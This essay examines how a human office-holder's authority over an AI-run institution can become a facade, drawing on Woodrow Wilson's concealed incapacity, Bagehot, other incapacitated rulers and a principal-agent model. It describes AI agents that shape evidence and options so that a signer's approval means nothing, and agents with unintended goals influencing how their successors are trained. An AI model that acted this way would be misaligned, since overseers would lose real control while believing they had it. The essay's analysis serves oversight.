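# Detecting When Human Authority over AI-Run Institutions Has Become a Facade

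## Nominal and real authority

Nominal authority is the legal right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over what the decision will be. One person often holds both, but many rulers have held nominal authority while other people governed in their names. After a stroke disabled US President Woodrow Wilson in 1919, for example, those around him handled much of the business of his office. Artificial intelligence makes a new version of this possible, in which a human is legally in charge of an institution but an AI system makes its decisions, or the people who run the system use it to make them. If the institution leads outsiders to believe that the human still decides, the human's authority is a facade.

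Economists mostly know the distinction from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which models how a boss with the right to overrule a subordinate can end up approving whatever the subordinate proposes. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a study of AI-assisted government that draws on the history of imperial China, uses the Latin terms *auctoritas* for the right to decide and *potestas* for the capacity to process the information that governing depends on.

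The head of a large organisation can have real authority without doing everything personally. It is harder to define what real authority requires, but *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that mix people and AI systems, offers a workable list. The person approving a proposal must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the proposal or pass it to someone else. Without those powers, the approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may have to answer for results they could not control.

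The office-holder is the person or body whose approval the rules require, and sign-off is the recorded act by which the office-holder approves a decision. An institution may hand the work behind a sign-off to AI long before anyone lets it hand over the sign-off itself. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) lists jobs in which a human must take responsibility for the result even if AI produced the analysis, such as a physician signing a diagnosis or an engineer stamping structural plans. Custom can have the same effect where no law applies, as when shareholders expect to hear the earnings from a chief executive. Tony Bader, a technology executive writing in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), gives the example of a recruiter who approves a shortlist after an AI system has filtered and ranked the candidates. The recruiter's signature shows who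 was accountable for the shortlist, but not who shaped it.

An operator is the person or organisation that configures, instructs or updates an AI system. An AI-run institution is one in which AI systems gather the evidence, frame the options, and draft and carry out most decisions. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, already do a good deal of this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the AI company Anthropic write more than 90 per cent of the code merged into its codebase, and that by August 2026 they led 26 per cent of its research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People there and at rival companies still set the broad direction and make the most consequential decisions. In government, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) describes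 agents taking on permits, benefits claims and document validation.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of AI and authority often focus on whether there is a "human in the loop", but people use the phrase for very different things. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux try to define it by asking what happens if the human does nothing. A human is in the loop if no decision can be issued without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead by default but the person can stop or change it. For example, a caseworker at a benefits office is in the loop if letters wait for the caseworker's approval, and on the loop if each letter goes out at midnight unless the caseworker pulls it.

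By this definition, a person whose sign-off is mandatory is always in the loop, however routine the signing has become. No decision can issue without the signer, but control means influencing which decision issues, and someone who approves everything has no such influence. Baum and Laux accept that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, is in the loop and oversees nothing. An alert person on the loop, with a switch that works, may protect the public better. Being in the loop is therefore a position in a workflow, and the person who holds it may have full real authority or none.

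*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, thinks the department no longer has the resources to keep a human in the loop. He would give AI agents minimal privileges, monitor the networks continuously, and have the agents do the work and report back. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop. Rojas made his case in public, and an agency that announces that its agents will act first and report afterwards may be taking a risk, but it is not pretending that humans approve each action.

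### Four arrangements

The cases differ in whether the office-holder controls outcomes and whether outsiders know the truth about this. Outsiders are the claimants, courts, voters, shareholders and others who depend on the institution or are supposed to check it.

| Arrangement | Does the office-holder control outcomes? | Do outsiders know the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rule | Yes, by making the decisions | Yes |
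| Acknowledged delegation | Yes, by setting terms for those who decide and taking decisions back when necessary | Yes |
| Open figurehead | No | Yes |
| Facade | No | No, they believe that the office-holder has control |

(There is a leftover possibility, in which the office-holder does control outcomes and outsiders think otherwise. A bank manager who refuses a loan and blames the computer is an example. This is dishonest, but the person with the legal responsibility is also the person with the power, so a complaint against the manager still reaches the right desk.)

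At a hypothetical agency that pays disability benefits, a statute allows only the director to grant or refuse claims. AI agents read the medical records, write to doctors for missing ones, and draft each decision with its reasons. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) covers a dispute over AI in a similar real setting, US veterans' benefits. Officials promised that human processors would stay, and Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had reported incorrect information from the claims technology.

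Under personal rule, the director of the imaginary agency reads the files herself. The agents save her some typing and searching, but she rejects drafts she thinks are wrong, and claimants can rightly blame her for a refusal. She can work this way on a few hundred difficult cases a year, but not on a few hundred thousand.

A large agency would more plausibly use acknowledged delegation. The director publishes the rules for ordinary claims and discloses that AI agents apply them. She checks samples of their decisions and reads complaints, and she has twice changed the rules after finding refusals she disliked. She also keeps enough trained caseworkers to take the claims back if she has to. She decides almost no claims herself, but she has real authority over all of them because she can change how they are decided.

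Suppose the caseworkers leave and the agents' reasoning becomes too complex for the director to follow. The agency could openly acknowledge that she is a figurehead. Its letters could explain that an AI system decided the claim and that her signature only gives the decision legal force, and the legislature could send appeals to a tribunal with power over the system and its operators.

Or the agency could keep its old form letter, which begins "I have reviewed your claim," and send out three thousand copies on an average day. The director tells a legislative committee that a human makes every decision. She may well believe it, since she approves every batch and nobody has ever forbidden her to refuse one. The one time she sent some claims back, the agents rewrote the reasons, the same refusals returned a week later, and she signed them. The old letter and the director's sincere testimony are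 enough to create a facade, without anyone plotting to deceive.

Inside the agency, the facade and the open figurehead have the same agents, batches and powerless signature, but from outside the facade can look like personal rule. Detecting a facade therefore requires establishing both whether the office-holder could have changed an outcome and what the institution has told people about this. The answers may differ between classes of decisions within one institution, so it makes sense to examine each class separately. For example, a director might control fraud policy but have no control over medical assessments.

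### Bagehot's powerless signer

A signature with no power behind it is not always a scandal. Walter Bagehot's *The English Constitution* (1867) divided the constitution into "dignified" parts, which win the public's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which do the governing. Queen Victoria headed the dignified parts and the prime minister headed the efficient ones. She had no veto, and Bagehot wrote that she would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. She also signed many documents that any clerk could have signed, and army commissions fell so far behind that some men received theirs years after leaving the service.

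The backlog was a nuisance, but the Queen's lack of power did not stop anyone from holding the government to account. The Cabinet was in effect a committee of the legislature, and the Queen's signature could not keep a ministry in office once it had lost the confidence of the House of Commons. Members of the Commons knew who governed without relying on the signature.

Real authority can shift a long way while the person who signs keeps the same title. Law books would not have revealed this shift in Britain. Bagehot thought that a legal digest would show a hundred royal powers somewhere between use and disuse. He also argued that the framers of the American constitution took the king for the real British executive because, in their experience, George III had governed, with Lord North as his agent. By the 1860s the relation between monarch and minister had reversed, though much of the old legal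 language remained.

Bagehot only partly supports the case for openness, however, because he also valued the monarchy as a "disguise" that let the country's real rulers change without "heedless people" noticing. He thought most English people would be startled to learn how close they were to electing their government. In the table's terms, Victoria was an open figurehead to a member of Parliament but part of something closer to a facade to a farm labourer. Most farm labourers could not vote, so their mistake did not deprive them of any check they actually had. Few people would accept that defence now. Bagehot himself conceded that, in the theory of free government, the people must watch every power and intervene when it is misused, and that a public kept in ignorance "cannot interpose if it does not know".

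His argument holds only in a limited form: a powerless signer does little harm as long as the people who can correct the real decision-maker know who or what that is.

### Who or what decides instead

If the benefits director is not making the decisions, an AI system that no person steers may be making them. Nobody at the agency or its supplier chose to refuse more claims for chronic pain, but the agents refuse more of them, perhaps because they learned from old files in which caseworkers had done so, or perhaps for a reason nobody has found. An AI system can rule in this sense without seeking power. Pistillo and colleagues are concerned with a more serious form, in which an AI company unknowingly hands its research to agents whose goals differ from those the company intended, and the agents then influence how their successors are trained and tested.

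The other possibility is that people secretly steer the system. An engineer at the supplier, or a finance official with access to the settings, adds an instruction to treat any missing record as grounds for refusal. The director signs the same letters as before, but the operators now hold the real authority and exercise it through the AI system. They may not work at the agency. Baum and Laux draw on the European Union's AI Act to distinguish the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it, and they point out that the provider remains responsible for updates throughout the period of use. The decisive change to a benefits system could therefore come from a company that no claimant has heard of.

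Neither the claimant nor the director could tell these cases apart from the letters alone, but they call for different remedies. Operators have contracts and motives, and a court can question them and bind them with an order. Replacing the AI model while they stay would achieve little, because they can give the next one the same instruction. If nobody controls the system, dismissing people will not help, and the agency has to change the system or withdraw it. An investigator who considers only one of these explanations may blame the algorithm and let the operators escape, or may look only for a guilty person, clear everybody and leave the fault in place. Mixed cases are also likely. Operators can sincerely believe that they control a system that has stopped following their instructions, and then they have no more real authority than the director.

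### What a facade damages

Courts, voters and shareholders try to change decisions by acting on the person they believe made them, but under a facade they act on the wrong person. For example, a court quashes a refusal and orders the director to reconsider, but she returns the file to the AI agents, which produce the same refusal with better reasons. Voters remove the minister responsible for the agency, the next minister appoints a new director, and the new director signs what the agents draft. Shareholders who replace a chief executive can get the same result. In each case the procedure is followed correctly and an office-holder may be penalised for the failure, but whoever or whatever made the decisions keeps making them.

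A serious objection is that the agents might assess claims better than any director, in which case claimants gain from the director's weakness. But this is an argument for an open figurehead, under which the same agents could make the same decisions and the agency could tell claimants the truth in its letters. An agency might still prefer the facade because the statute requires a human decision, or because the public would object if it knew a machine was deciding. Those are matters for the legislature, which cannot address them while it believes that a human is deciding.

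A facade may also make mistakes harder to notice. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that greater state capacity and more digitised administration were associated with fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after controlling for growth of the AI sector. Niu interprets this as capable administrations absorbing errors internally, so that fewer become public and open to political challenge. Capable administrations might also just make fewer errors, and a count of public incidents cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Niu presents the comparison as a check on whether the idea is plausible, and it does not support a stronger claim.

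## How others governed in the name of incapacitated leaders

When a leader becomes too ill to govern, the work often passes to the people who control what reaches the leader and what goes out in the leader's name. Woodrow Wilson's last seventeen months as US President are an unusually well-documented example, because his doctors, wife and secretary all left papers. Their accounts conflict on several points, including how much of the governing Wilson still did himself.

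### The diagnosis and the bulletins

In September 1919, President Wilson was touring the western states to win support for the Treaty of Versailles and the League of Nations it would create. He fell ill, returned to Washington, and had a severe stroke on the morning of 2 October. Francis Dercum, a neurologist from Philadelphia, examined him that afternoon. *Dr. Dercum's Memoranda* (Dercum, 1919) records that Wilson's left arm and leg were completely paralyzed, and that he was drowsy but answered every question sensibly. Dercum diagnosed a probable clot in an artery on the right side of the brain, and told Wilson's wife, Edith, and his daughter Margaret.

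The public learned much less. Cary Grayson, the White House physician, "thought it wise to issue general statements only", according to Dercum. The first bulletin, quoted in *The last days of Woodrow Wilson* (Doherty, 2024), called Wilson "a very sick man" in need of absolute rest. Ten days later, Grayson would neither confirm nor deny a rumour of a brain lesion, according to *President Wilson's Illness* (Dominion, 1919), a wire report in a New Zealand newspaper. That same week, Dominion (1919) reported that the New York *World* had published a letter in which Grayson told a friend that the President's mind was as good as ever.

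Grayson may have believed this. *Note on President's Health* (Grayson, 1919) describes Wilson on 11 October as so weak that speaking was an exertion, but Dercum examined him the same day and found his mind unchanged. When a nurse reported that Wilson had moved his left leg, Wilson interrupted to say the movement was "purely mechanical". Grayson left out the paralysis and its cause. The biographer John Milton Cooper, interviewed for Statecraft's *How to Hide the President's Condition*, says the White House talked of "nervous exhaustion" and never used the word "stroke". The country heard about the stroke in February 1920, when a urologist who had treated Wilson mentioned it in passing.

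Historians disagree about who drove the secrecy. According to *Woodrow Wilson: The end of the Wilson administration, 1919–1921*, Grayson and Dercum planned a full disclosure in mid-October 1919 and Edith Wilson vetoed it. The biographer Patricia O'Toole says in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Wilson's stroke shows stakes of secrets about presidential health* (2014) that in the spring of 1920 Grayson was taking the lead in the cover-up, in line with Edith Wilson's wishes. Both may be right, since Grayson could have wanted to tell the truth in October and become the main author of the concealment by April.

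### The cabinet's question

Robert Lansing, the Secretary of State, tried to find out whether the President could still do his job. The Constitution gave the president's powers to the vice-president in case of "inability", but it did not specify who should determine this, a gap that the Twenty-Fifth Amendment addressed only in 1967. The day after the stroke, Lansing took the text to Joseph Tumulty, the President's secretary, a role similar to a modern chief of staff. In his memoir, *Woodrow Wilson as I Know Him*, Tumulty recalls asking who would certify the disability. Lansing hinted that Tumulty or Grayson could. Tumulty refused to help oust a man who had been kind to him, and Grayson, who had just walked in, refused too. Tumulty added that if anyone outside the White House tried to certify the disability, he and Grayson would repudiate it together.

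Outsiders therefore had no realistic way to establish that Wilson was unfit. The people who knew enough to declare him unfit refused to, and they had promised to contradict anyone else who did.

Lansing convened the cabinet anyway on 6 October. HistoryNet describes a two-hour meeting in which he asked who should decide whether the President was disabled, and whether the cabinet should run the executive branch in the meantime. The secretaries answered neither question. They called in Grayson, who blamed Wilson's condition on indigestion and "a depleted nervous system" and described his mind as "not only clear but very active", although Dercum had confirmed the diagnosis of paralysis two days earlier. Grayson also objected that Lansing had no right to convene the cabinet without the President's knowledge. Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, ended the confrontation by asking Grayson to take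 the President their good wishes.

Vice-President Thomas Marshall was no more willing to force the issue. He would take over only if Congress declared Wilson incapacitated and Edith Wilson and Grayson agreed, which gave the inner circle a veto over its own removal. Cooper still thinks Marshall's position was honourable, since he was hearing optimistic reports from the White House and the senators who approached him were in effect proposing a coup.

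### Five controls

Keeping Wilson in office depended on controlling who could see him, the information he received, the papers that left his room, his signature and his public appearances.

The simplest method was to control access to the leader. For weeks after his 1919 stroke, President Woodrow Wilson saw almost nobody except medical staff and family. When Vice President Thomas Marshall came to wish him well, Wilson's wife, Edith, turned him away. *Edith Wilson*, a profile from the Miller Center, a research institute on the presidency, dates the end of Wilson's near-total isolation to January 1920.

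Edith Wilson also decided which papers the president saw, and she withheld even newspapers if she thought they would upset him. Her reason was medical. *The Stroke That Secretly Paralyzed a President* (Klein, 2025) quotes her memoir, in which Dercum warns that each new anxiety would be like "turning a knife in an open wound". Tumulty recalled that she and Grayson had warned him not to alarm Wilson with pessimistic reports. Klein adds that cabinet secretaries could submit only questions that Wilson could answer yes or no, which meant that whoever worded a question had already ruled out other answers. Power over which options and evidence reach a decision-maker is called agenda control. The cabinet secretaries who worded the questions shared this power with Edith Wilson, who chose which questions to deliver.

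Wilson noticed. On 17 November he received Gilbert Hitchcock, the Democratic leader in the Senate, to discuss the treaty. Grayson (1919), in *Hitchcock Interview with the President on the Peace Treaty*, took down Wilson's complaint that his wife and his doctor had "purposely kept a good deal from me". Wilson spent much of an hour questioning Hitchcock about the past month, and then asked him to send a short daily note on events in the Senate. In other words, the President was trying to open a second channel of information, past his own wife and doctor. (That the complaint survives in Grayson's own notes makes it easier to believe.)

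Edith Wilson worded the messages that left the President's sickroom. In *Mrs. Woodrow Wilson to the Secretary of State*, a note to Lansing of 2 December about the American peace delegation in Paris, Wilson (1919) wrote that "the President feels it will do no harm" to delay the delegation's departure by some days, and signed with her own initials. Lansing had no means of knowing whether this was her husband's view.

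People who wanted something from the President adjusted to this. A telegram from Paris that week, filed as *Bernard M. Baruch to Cary T. Grayson* (1919), asked the doctor to bring the delegation's withdrawal to Mrs Wilson's attention and did not mention the President. *BF Irvine to Cary T. Grayson* (1919) gave the doctor intelligence about Senate votes to pass on if he saw fit. *HB Wilson to Cary T. Grayson* (1919) said that naval families would consider Grayson a Santa Claus if he could get a bill on officers' housing allowances signed quickly. These messages show whom well-placed people thought they had to persuade, but they don't prove that Grayson or Edith Wilson made the decisions.

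There is little evidence about whether anyone forged Wilson's signature. Edith Wilson insisted that she never signed official documents. In Princeton Alumni Weekly, a visitor recalls that when he was a boy, she praised his drawing as the best forgery of Wilson's signature "since Tumulty did it", but she was joking to put a shy child at ease. Wilson's circle often didn't need a signature. A bill that a president neither signs nor returns within ten days becomes law if Congress is still sitting, and HistoryNet counts twenty-eight bills that became law without Wilson's signature. For legislation, then, the President was on the loop rather than in it, because the government could enact bills without any action from him.

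Public appearances were harder to avoid. King Albert and Queen Elisabeth of Belgium were touring the United States, and refusing to receive them would have caused gossip. On 30 October they visited Wilson, who was propped up in a bedroom with the curtains drawn and a blanket over his left arm. Staff seated them on his right, where he could see them. He managed fifteen minutes of conversation, and the newspapers reported the visit favourably.

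### The senators' visit

The more dangerous visitors were two senators who came on 5 December to ask Wilson for his views on Mexico. Kidnappers there had seized William Jenkins, an American consular agent, and Mexican authorities had later arrested him on suspicion of staging the crime. Lansing sent Mexico a threatening note. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked whether he had consulted the President, he admitted that he had not done so since September. The committee then appointed Hitchcock and Albert Fall to see Wilson. Fall, a Republican from New Mexico, had shouted on the Senate floor that the country had a "petticoat government" and that Mrs Wilson was president.

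*How Edith Wilson Kept Herself—and Her Husband—in the White House*, a Smithsonian magazine excerpt from the historian Rebecca Boggs Roberts's 2023 biography, gives the fullest account of what followed. Fall demanded a meeting, expecting the usual refusal. Tumulty offered him 2:30 that afternoon. Fall, now suspicious, suggested waiting a few days, but Tumulty insisted.

Tumulty, Grayson and Edith Wilson then held what they called a dress rehearsal, with help from Robert Woolley, the Democratic Party's head of publicity. Wilson had slumped to one side when his wife tried him in a wheelchair, so they decided he would receive the senators in bed with his head raised. Wilson let them shave him, and Edith Wilson drew a blanket over his paralysed left side and tucked it under his chin. Tumulty laid a copy of the Senate's report on Mexico on a table within reach of his good right hand. Grayson placed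 the chairs where the senators would have a poor view of Wilson's left side, and lit the chairs brightly while leaving the bed in shadow.

The senators arrived with more than a hundred reporters behind them. Grayson told Fall the visit had no particular time limit. Edith Wilson held a pencil in one hand and a notebook in the other to avoid shaking Fall's hand, and she stayed to take notes. The president greeted Fall with a firm handshake and waved him to the chair. When Fall asked whether he had seen the committee's report, the president picked it up from the table and said he had a copy right there. According to Cooper, he had not read it. Fall did most of the talking. Grayson, who had left the room for a telephone call, then returned and announced that Jenkins was free, which removed the official reason for the visit. The meeting lasted about 45 minutes.

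As the White House had hoped, Fall told reporters downstairs that Wilson was mentally alert and fully able to pass judgement on the Mexican problem (Fox, 1919, *President Wilson, Mind Alert, Jokes With Hitchcock and Fall*). Fox stressed that Fall was a blunt man and a pronounced political enemy of the President, which made his verdict more convincing than Grayson's bulletins.

Accounts of the staging differ on how the room was lit. Grayson (1919), in *Fall and Hitchcock Interview with the President on the Peace Treaty*, said Wilson had ordered every electric light in the room turned on so that the senators could see everything. Ike Hoover, the White House usher, remembered that a visitor coming from the bright part of the house could see almost nothing. Grayson was defending his own honesty and Hoover was writing years later, so the question may never be settled.

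Grayson complained in the same notes that Senator George Moses had told a constituent that Wilson's right side was paralysed. Fox reported that Wilson's handshake had disproved the rumour about his right hand. Wilson was in fact paralysed on his left side, so by showing that his right hand worked, the senators helped to discredit the true claim that he was paralysed. Edith Wilson later wrote, with some satisfaction, that Fall had even credited her husband with the use of his left side.

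The senators established that Wilson could hold a conversation for forty-five minutes, on a subject he knew in advance, with his wife in the room. They did not ask who read the incoming mail, who wrote the replies, or when he had last changed a decision that someone else had drafted. Fall looked for visible signs of incapacity, such as drooling or rambling, and found none. A healthy director of an AI-run benefits agency would pass the same test without preparation, whether or not they controlled the agency's decisions.

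### Lansing's dismissal and the work left undone

In February 1920 Wilson wrote to ask Lansing whether he had been calling cabinet meetings, and rebuked him for taking on presidential authority. Lansing resigned on 12 February. Lansing's own book, *The Peace Negotiations*, quotes Wilson's wish for a secretary "whose mind would more willingly go along with mine". Tumulty thought the deeper cause was Lansing's conduct in Paris and his notes to Mexico. Cooper considers the stated reasons half-baked but still thinks Lansing deserved to go. The Spectator (1920) observed that American opinion seemed to side with Lansing, since informal cabinet meetings looked natural while the President was ill. Whatever Wilson's motives, Lansing lost his job over the meeting at which he had formally asked whether the President could govern.

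Wilson had doubts of his own. At two in the morning on 13 April he called for Grayson and told him that if he was only "half-efficient" he should hand the office to the Vice-President. *Cary T. Grayson Diary* (1920) records Grayson's answer that Wilson was doing more than he realised, and that a cabinet meeting would prove it to him. Wilson met with the cabinet the next day, for the first time since the stroke. The diary's next entry describes a plan for Grayson to walk in after an hour as a signal to stop. Wilson shook his head at him twice, and gave way only when Grayson came back with Edith Wilson after an hour and a half. Grayson thought the meeting had done Wilson good. David Houston, the Treasury Secretary, thought Wilson looked haggard and had trouble keeping his mind on the discussion.

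At that meeting Wilson told A. Mitchell Palmer, his Attorney General, not to let the country "see red". Palmer had spent the winter rounding up suspected communists on weak evidence, and Cooper says Wilson did not know about the roundups. Tumulty had written the President's annual message to Congress in December, and the Speaker of the House said he could find no trace of the President in it. O'Toole says important business besides the treaty went undone for the rest of the term, while Tumulty and the cabinet ran a "holding pattern" presidency.

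The government still functioned to some extent, partly because Wilson had always let his department heads work without daily direction. This also made his absence harder to detect, since department heads who rarely heard from him would not find another month of silence strange.

Wilson wanted a third term. His inner circle had assured everyone that he was fit for office, but they did not think he was fit to serve again. Before the Democratic convention in the summer of 1920, Grayson told Senator Carter Glass to stop the idea because Wilson was in "absolutely no condition" for it. On 4 November 1920, Wilson appeared in public for the first time since his stroke, in a wheelchair. He left office on 4 March 1921.

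### How much Edith Wilson decided

Edith Wilson called these months her "stewardship". She wrote in her memoir that she never made a single decision about public affairs, and chose only what was important enough to show her husband and when.

There is good evidence that Wilson made some decisions himself, and the clearest concerns the treaty. A compromise with the Republicans, who wanted to attach reservations to protect Congress's power to declare war, might have carried it through the Senate. Edith Wilson begged her husband to accept one and "get this awful thing settled". He refused, and in March 1920 the treaty fell seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. If she had been governing in his name, the United States might well have joined the League. He also dismissed Lansing against Tumulty's advice about the timing. When Tumulty asked in December 1919 what he meant to tell Congress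 about the treaty, he replied "Let them speculate"; *Cary T. Grayson Note* (Grayson, 1919) records the exchange. Tumulty's claim that Wilson was never out of touch for a whole week with any matter requiring his judgement is hard to believe of October, when an infection had Wilson drifting in and out of consciousness.

Edith Wilson weakened her own account by admitting that she constantly chose what was important enough for the president to see, since that choice is itself a decision about public affairs. Asked how she chose, she said, "I just decided", and explained that she knew pretty well what he thought of things. She interviewed Houston for the Treasury and told him that he had the post. Cooper thinks that whoever controls access to a president is to some extent president. Even the Miller Center's more sympathetic profile concludes that she made political decisions, though without meaning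 to. There is also reason to doubt her memoir. It is the source for the story that Dercum advised against resignation because the job was Wilson's best reason to recover, and Cooper agrees with an earlier medical biographer that no responsible doctor would have given that advice.

A third possibility is that much of the time nobody was making decisions. *The end of the Wilson administration* portrays Edith Wilson as neither wanting to be acting president nor knowing how, and describes power passing to Tumulty and the department heads. Cooper says the executive branch "functioned without a president".

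These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Wilson made the decisions about the treaty, his wife decided what he would hear about, the departments handled their own business, and some matters simply waited. Even over the treaty his authority was incomplete, because he could override everyone around him but could not inspect the evidence. Cooper reports that he refused to believe Hitchcock's warning that the treaty would fail without the reservations. A neurologist whom Cooper consulted suspected that months of solitude had damaged Wilson's judgement as much as the stroke had.

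### Salazar, Fahd and Bouteflika

In September 1968 a brain haemorrhage left António de Oliveira Salazar, Portugal's dictator since the 1930s, in a coma. The country's president appointed Marcelo Caetano to replace him. Salazar then unexpectedly recovered enough to talk, and those around him could not bring themselves to tell him he had lost his job. Until he died in July 1970, ministers kept visiting to discuss affairs of state as if he still ran the government. This was almost the opposite of a facade, because the public knew who governed while Salazar did not. His sincere belief that he was in charge was no evidence that he was, which is a reason to be careful with sincere testimony from others whose job is to sign off on decisions.

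King Fahd of Saudi Arabia had a stroke in 1995 and kept the throne until his death ten years later. His half-brother, Crown Prince Abdullah, formally took charge for some weeks in early 1996 and then ran the country in practice. Foreign governments knew to deal with Abdullah. The court did not publish an honest account of Fahd's health, but it did not need to hide that Abdullah was governing, because he was next in line. Fahd was closer to an open figurehead than Wilson was.

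Abdelaziz Bouteflika's presidency of Algeria was closer to a facade. After a stroke in 2013 he almost stopped speaking in public, yet he won a fourth term in 2014 while his allies campaigned for him. He addressed the nation in letters that other people read aloud, so the public could neither hear him speak nor question him. At ceremonies, a framed portrait took his place. Many Algerians suspected that his brother Saïd and a group of allies were ruling through him. The arrangement collapsed in 2019, after the announcement that he would seek a fifth term set off mass protests.

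The circle around Bouteflika used the same controls as Wilson's, but it largely replaced appearances with documents and pictures, whereas Wilson's circle risked letting a hostile senator into his bedroom. Abdullah needed these controls much less, because he could appear in person as the man in charge.

### The captive king

In *When Illness Strikes the Leader* (1993), psychiatrist Jerrold Post and political scientist Robert Robins described how a sick ruler, whom they called a "captive king", and his inner circle depend on each other. The ruler needs the circle to do the work and hide his illness. Its members need him because most of them hold no office that would let them govern in their own names, and their power ends when he leaves. Each side can ruin the other, so both have a reason to keep the arrangement going.

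A ruler's inner circle also supplies most of what he knows. *Selfobjects* (Post, 2014) traces some leaders' grave miscalculations to the wives and advisers who inform and counsel them. A ruler who relies on such people to learn about his own condition may never find out that he should step down. When Wilson came close to resigning in April 1920, he consulted Grayson, a member of his circle.

Backers outside the inner circle make candour even riskier. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, they stay loyal only while they expect the leader to keep delivering power and money, and they start courting a successor once they learn that he is gravely ill. The essay suggests that this is why rulers such as Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe went abroad for treatment, where doctors were less likely to gossip to the wrong people. The ruler may therefore want his illness kept secret as much as his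 courtiers do.

Wilson's case fits the theory only partly. He depended on his wife and his doctor as completely as any captive king, but they do not seem to have wanted his power. "I am not thinking of the country now," Edith Wilson told one group of would-be visitors, "I am thinking of my husband." She too worked to stop the third term, though it would have prolonged whatever power she had. People can conceal a leader's incapacity out of devotion, and an investigator who looked only for those who profit from the concealment would have missed her. Still, the theory identifies a danger that exists even when the leader is healthy. An operator whose AI system governs through a director's signature also needs that director to stay in post, and has little reason to tell her how weak her position is.

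These cases are also limited as evidence because all of them were exposed. Wilson's doctors kept notes that later became public, and Bouteflika's absence was so obvious that Algerians joked about the portrait. A completely successful concealment would look like an ordinary term of office and would not appear in any history of the subject. Illness alone can stay hidden for a long time, as French President François Mitterrand's cancer did for more than a decade. Nobody knows how many inner circles have governed without discovery, or for how long, and they may have been better at concealment than the ones we know about.

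## How an AI system or its operators can decide behind a human signature

Wilson lost much of his real authority because he was ill, but a healthy office-holder can lose as much through a series of sensible decisions about what is worth checking. Economists have modelled how this can happen without anyone lying.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) must pick one project from several that look alike at first. At least one is so bad that neither would choose without knowing more. The principal's best project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent's interests match hers. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e.

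An informed principal picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, she approves the proposal, because her expected payoff from it, αB, is better than nothing and much better than she would get from a blind guess. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, even though the principal has the right to overrule every proposal. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her own effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB.

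The principal chooses E, and a higher E takes more effort. If she learns nothing herself, she can still expect αeB from the agent, so learning the answer gains her only (1 − αe)B. She stops investigating when the marginal cost of effort reaches that amount. The more capable the agent is, and the closer its interests are to hers, the less she checks.

Suppose the principal is the director of the imaginary benefits agency and the agent is its AI system. If B is 1 and the cost of her effort is E²/2, her best choice is E = 1 − αe.

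| Situation | α | e | Director's E | AI system's real authority | Director's payoff before effort costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre system | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Excellent system | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Excellent system, α falls, director unaware | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Excellent system, α falls, director aware | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

When the excellent system arrives, the director cuts her checking from 0.55 to 0.1. This is the right choice, and her payoff rises, but it also quadruples the system's real authority. If α then falls to 0.5 without her noticing, her payoff drops from 0.91 to 0.55, lower than it was with the mediocre system.

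In the simplest version of the model, only two projects matter, and α is the probability that both sides prefer the same one. If the agency issues 3,000 decisions a day and the director properly investigates a random tenth of them, she would disagree with about 30 of those 300 while α was 0.9 and about 150 once it fell to 0.5. That change would be hard to miss. The decline stays hidden only if her checks are not independent, for example because she compares the system's decisions with the system's own account of each case.

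The same logic applies to the staff below her. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model so that an AI system does the principal's learning for her, with no effort required, while a human employee decides how hard to work. The employee works less as the system improves, even if the employee keeps the right to decide. In one worked case where the employee holds that right, the organisation gains from the system only if its chance of finding the best choice is at least α. With α at 0.9, a system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time does more harm through lost human attention than good. They conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better with a less reliable system than it could have bought. This is theory without data, but it implies that an agency cannot judge a new system by its accuracy alone.

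### From the claim to the letter

At the benefits agency, the director's attention runs out first. Even if she spent eight hours a day only approving letters, she would have less than ten seconds for each of the 3,000. In an extension of the model, Aghion and Tirole give the principal several subordinates. With ten mediocre systems instead of one, and the other numbers unchanged, the director's chance of learning the right answer in each case falls from 0.55 to 0.055. Urgency has a similar effect, and if α is high enough, a hurried principal approves without looking.

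They also find that a well-run organisation will always overload its bosses somewhat, because human subordinates show more initiative when the boss is too busy to overrule them. AI agents do not need that encouragement, so an agency that overloads its director loses control without gaining initiative in return. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, calls it crucial to determine how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. An agency that has never measured this has little basis for claiming that its director reviews the letters.

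More time would not solve the whole problem, because the system also selects the evidence. In a chronic pain claim, the AI agents decide which doctors to write to, how long to wait for an answer, and which pages of the medical history go into the summary. If they never write to the pain specialist, the file supports a refusal, and a director who reads every word of it will agree. The system also sets the options. A screen that offers only "refuse" and "refuse with advice on reapplying" leaves out paying the claimant while the agency looks for the missing letter. Edith Wilson controlled her husband's agenda in a similar way by choosing which papers reached him.

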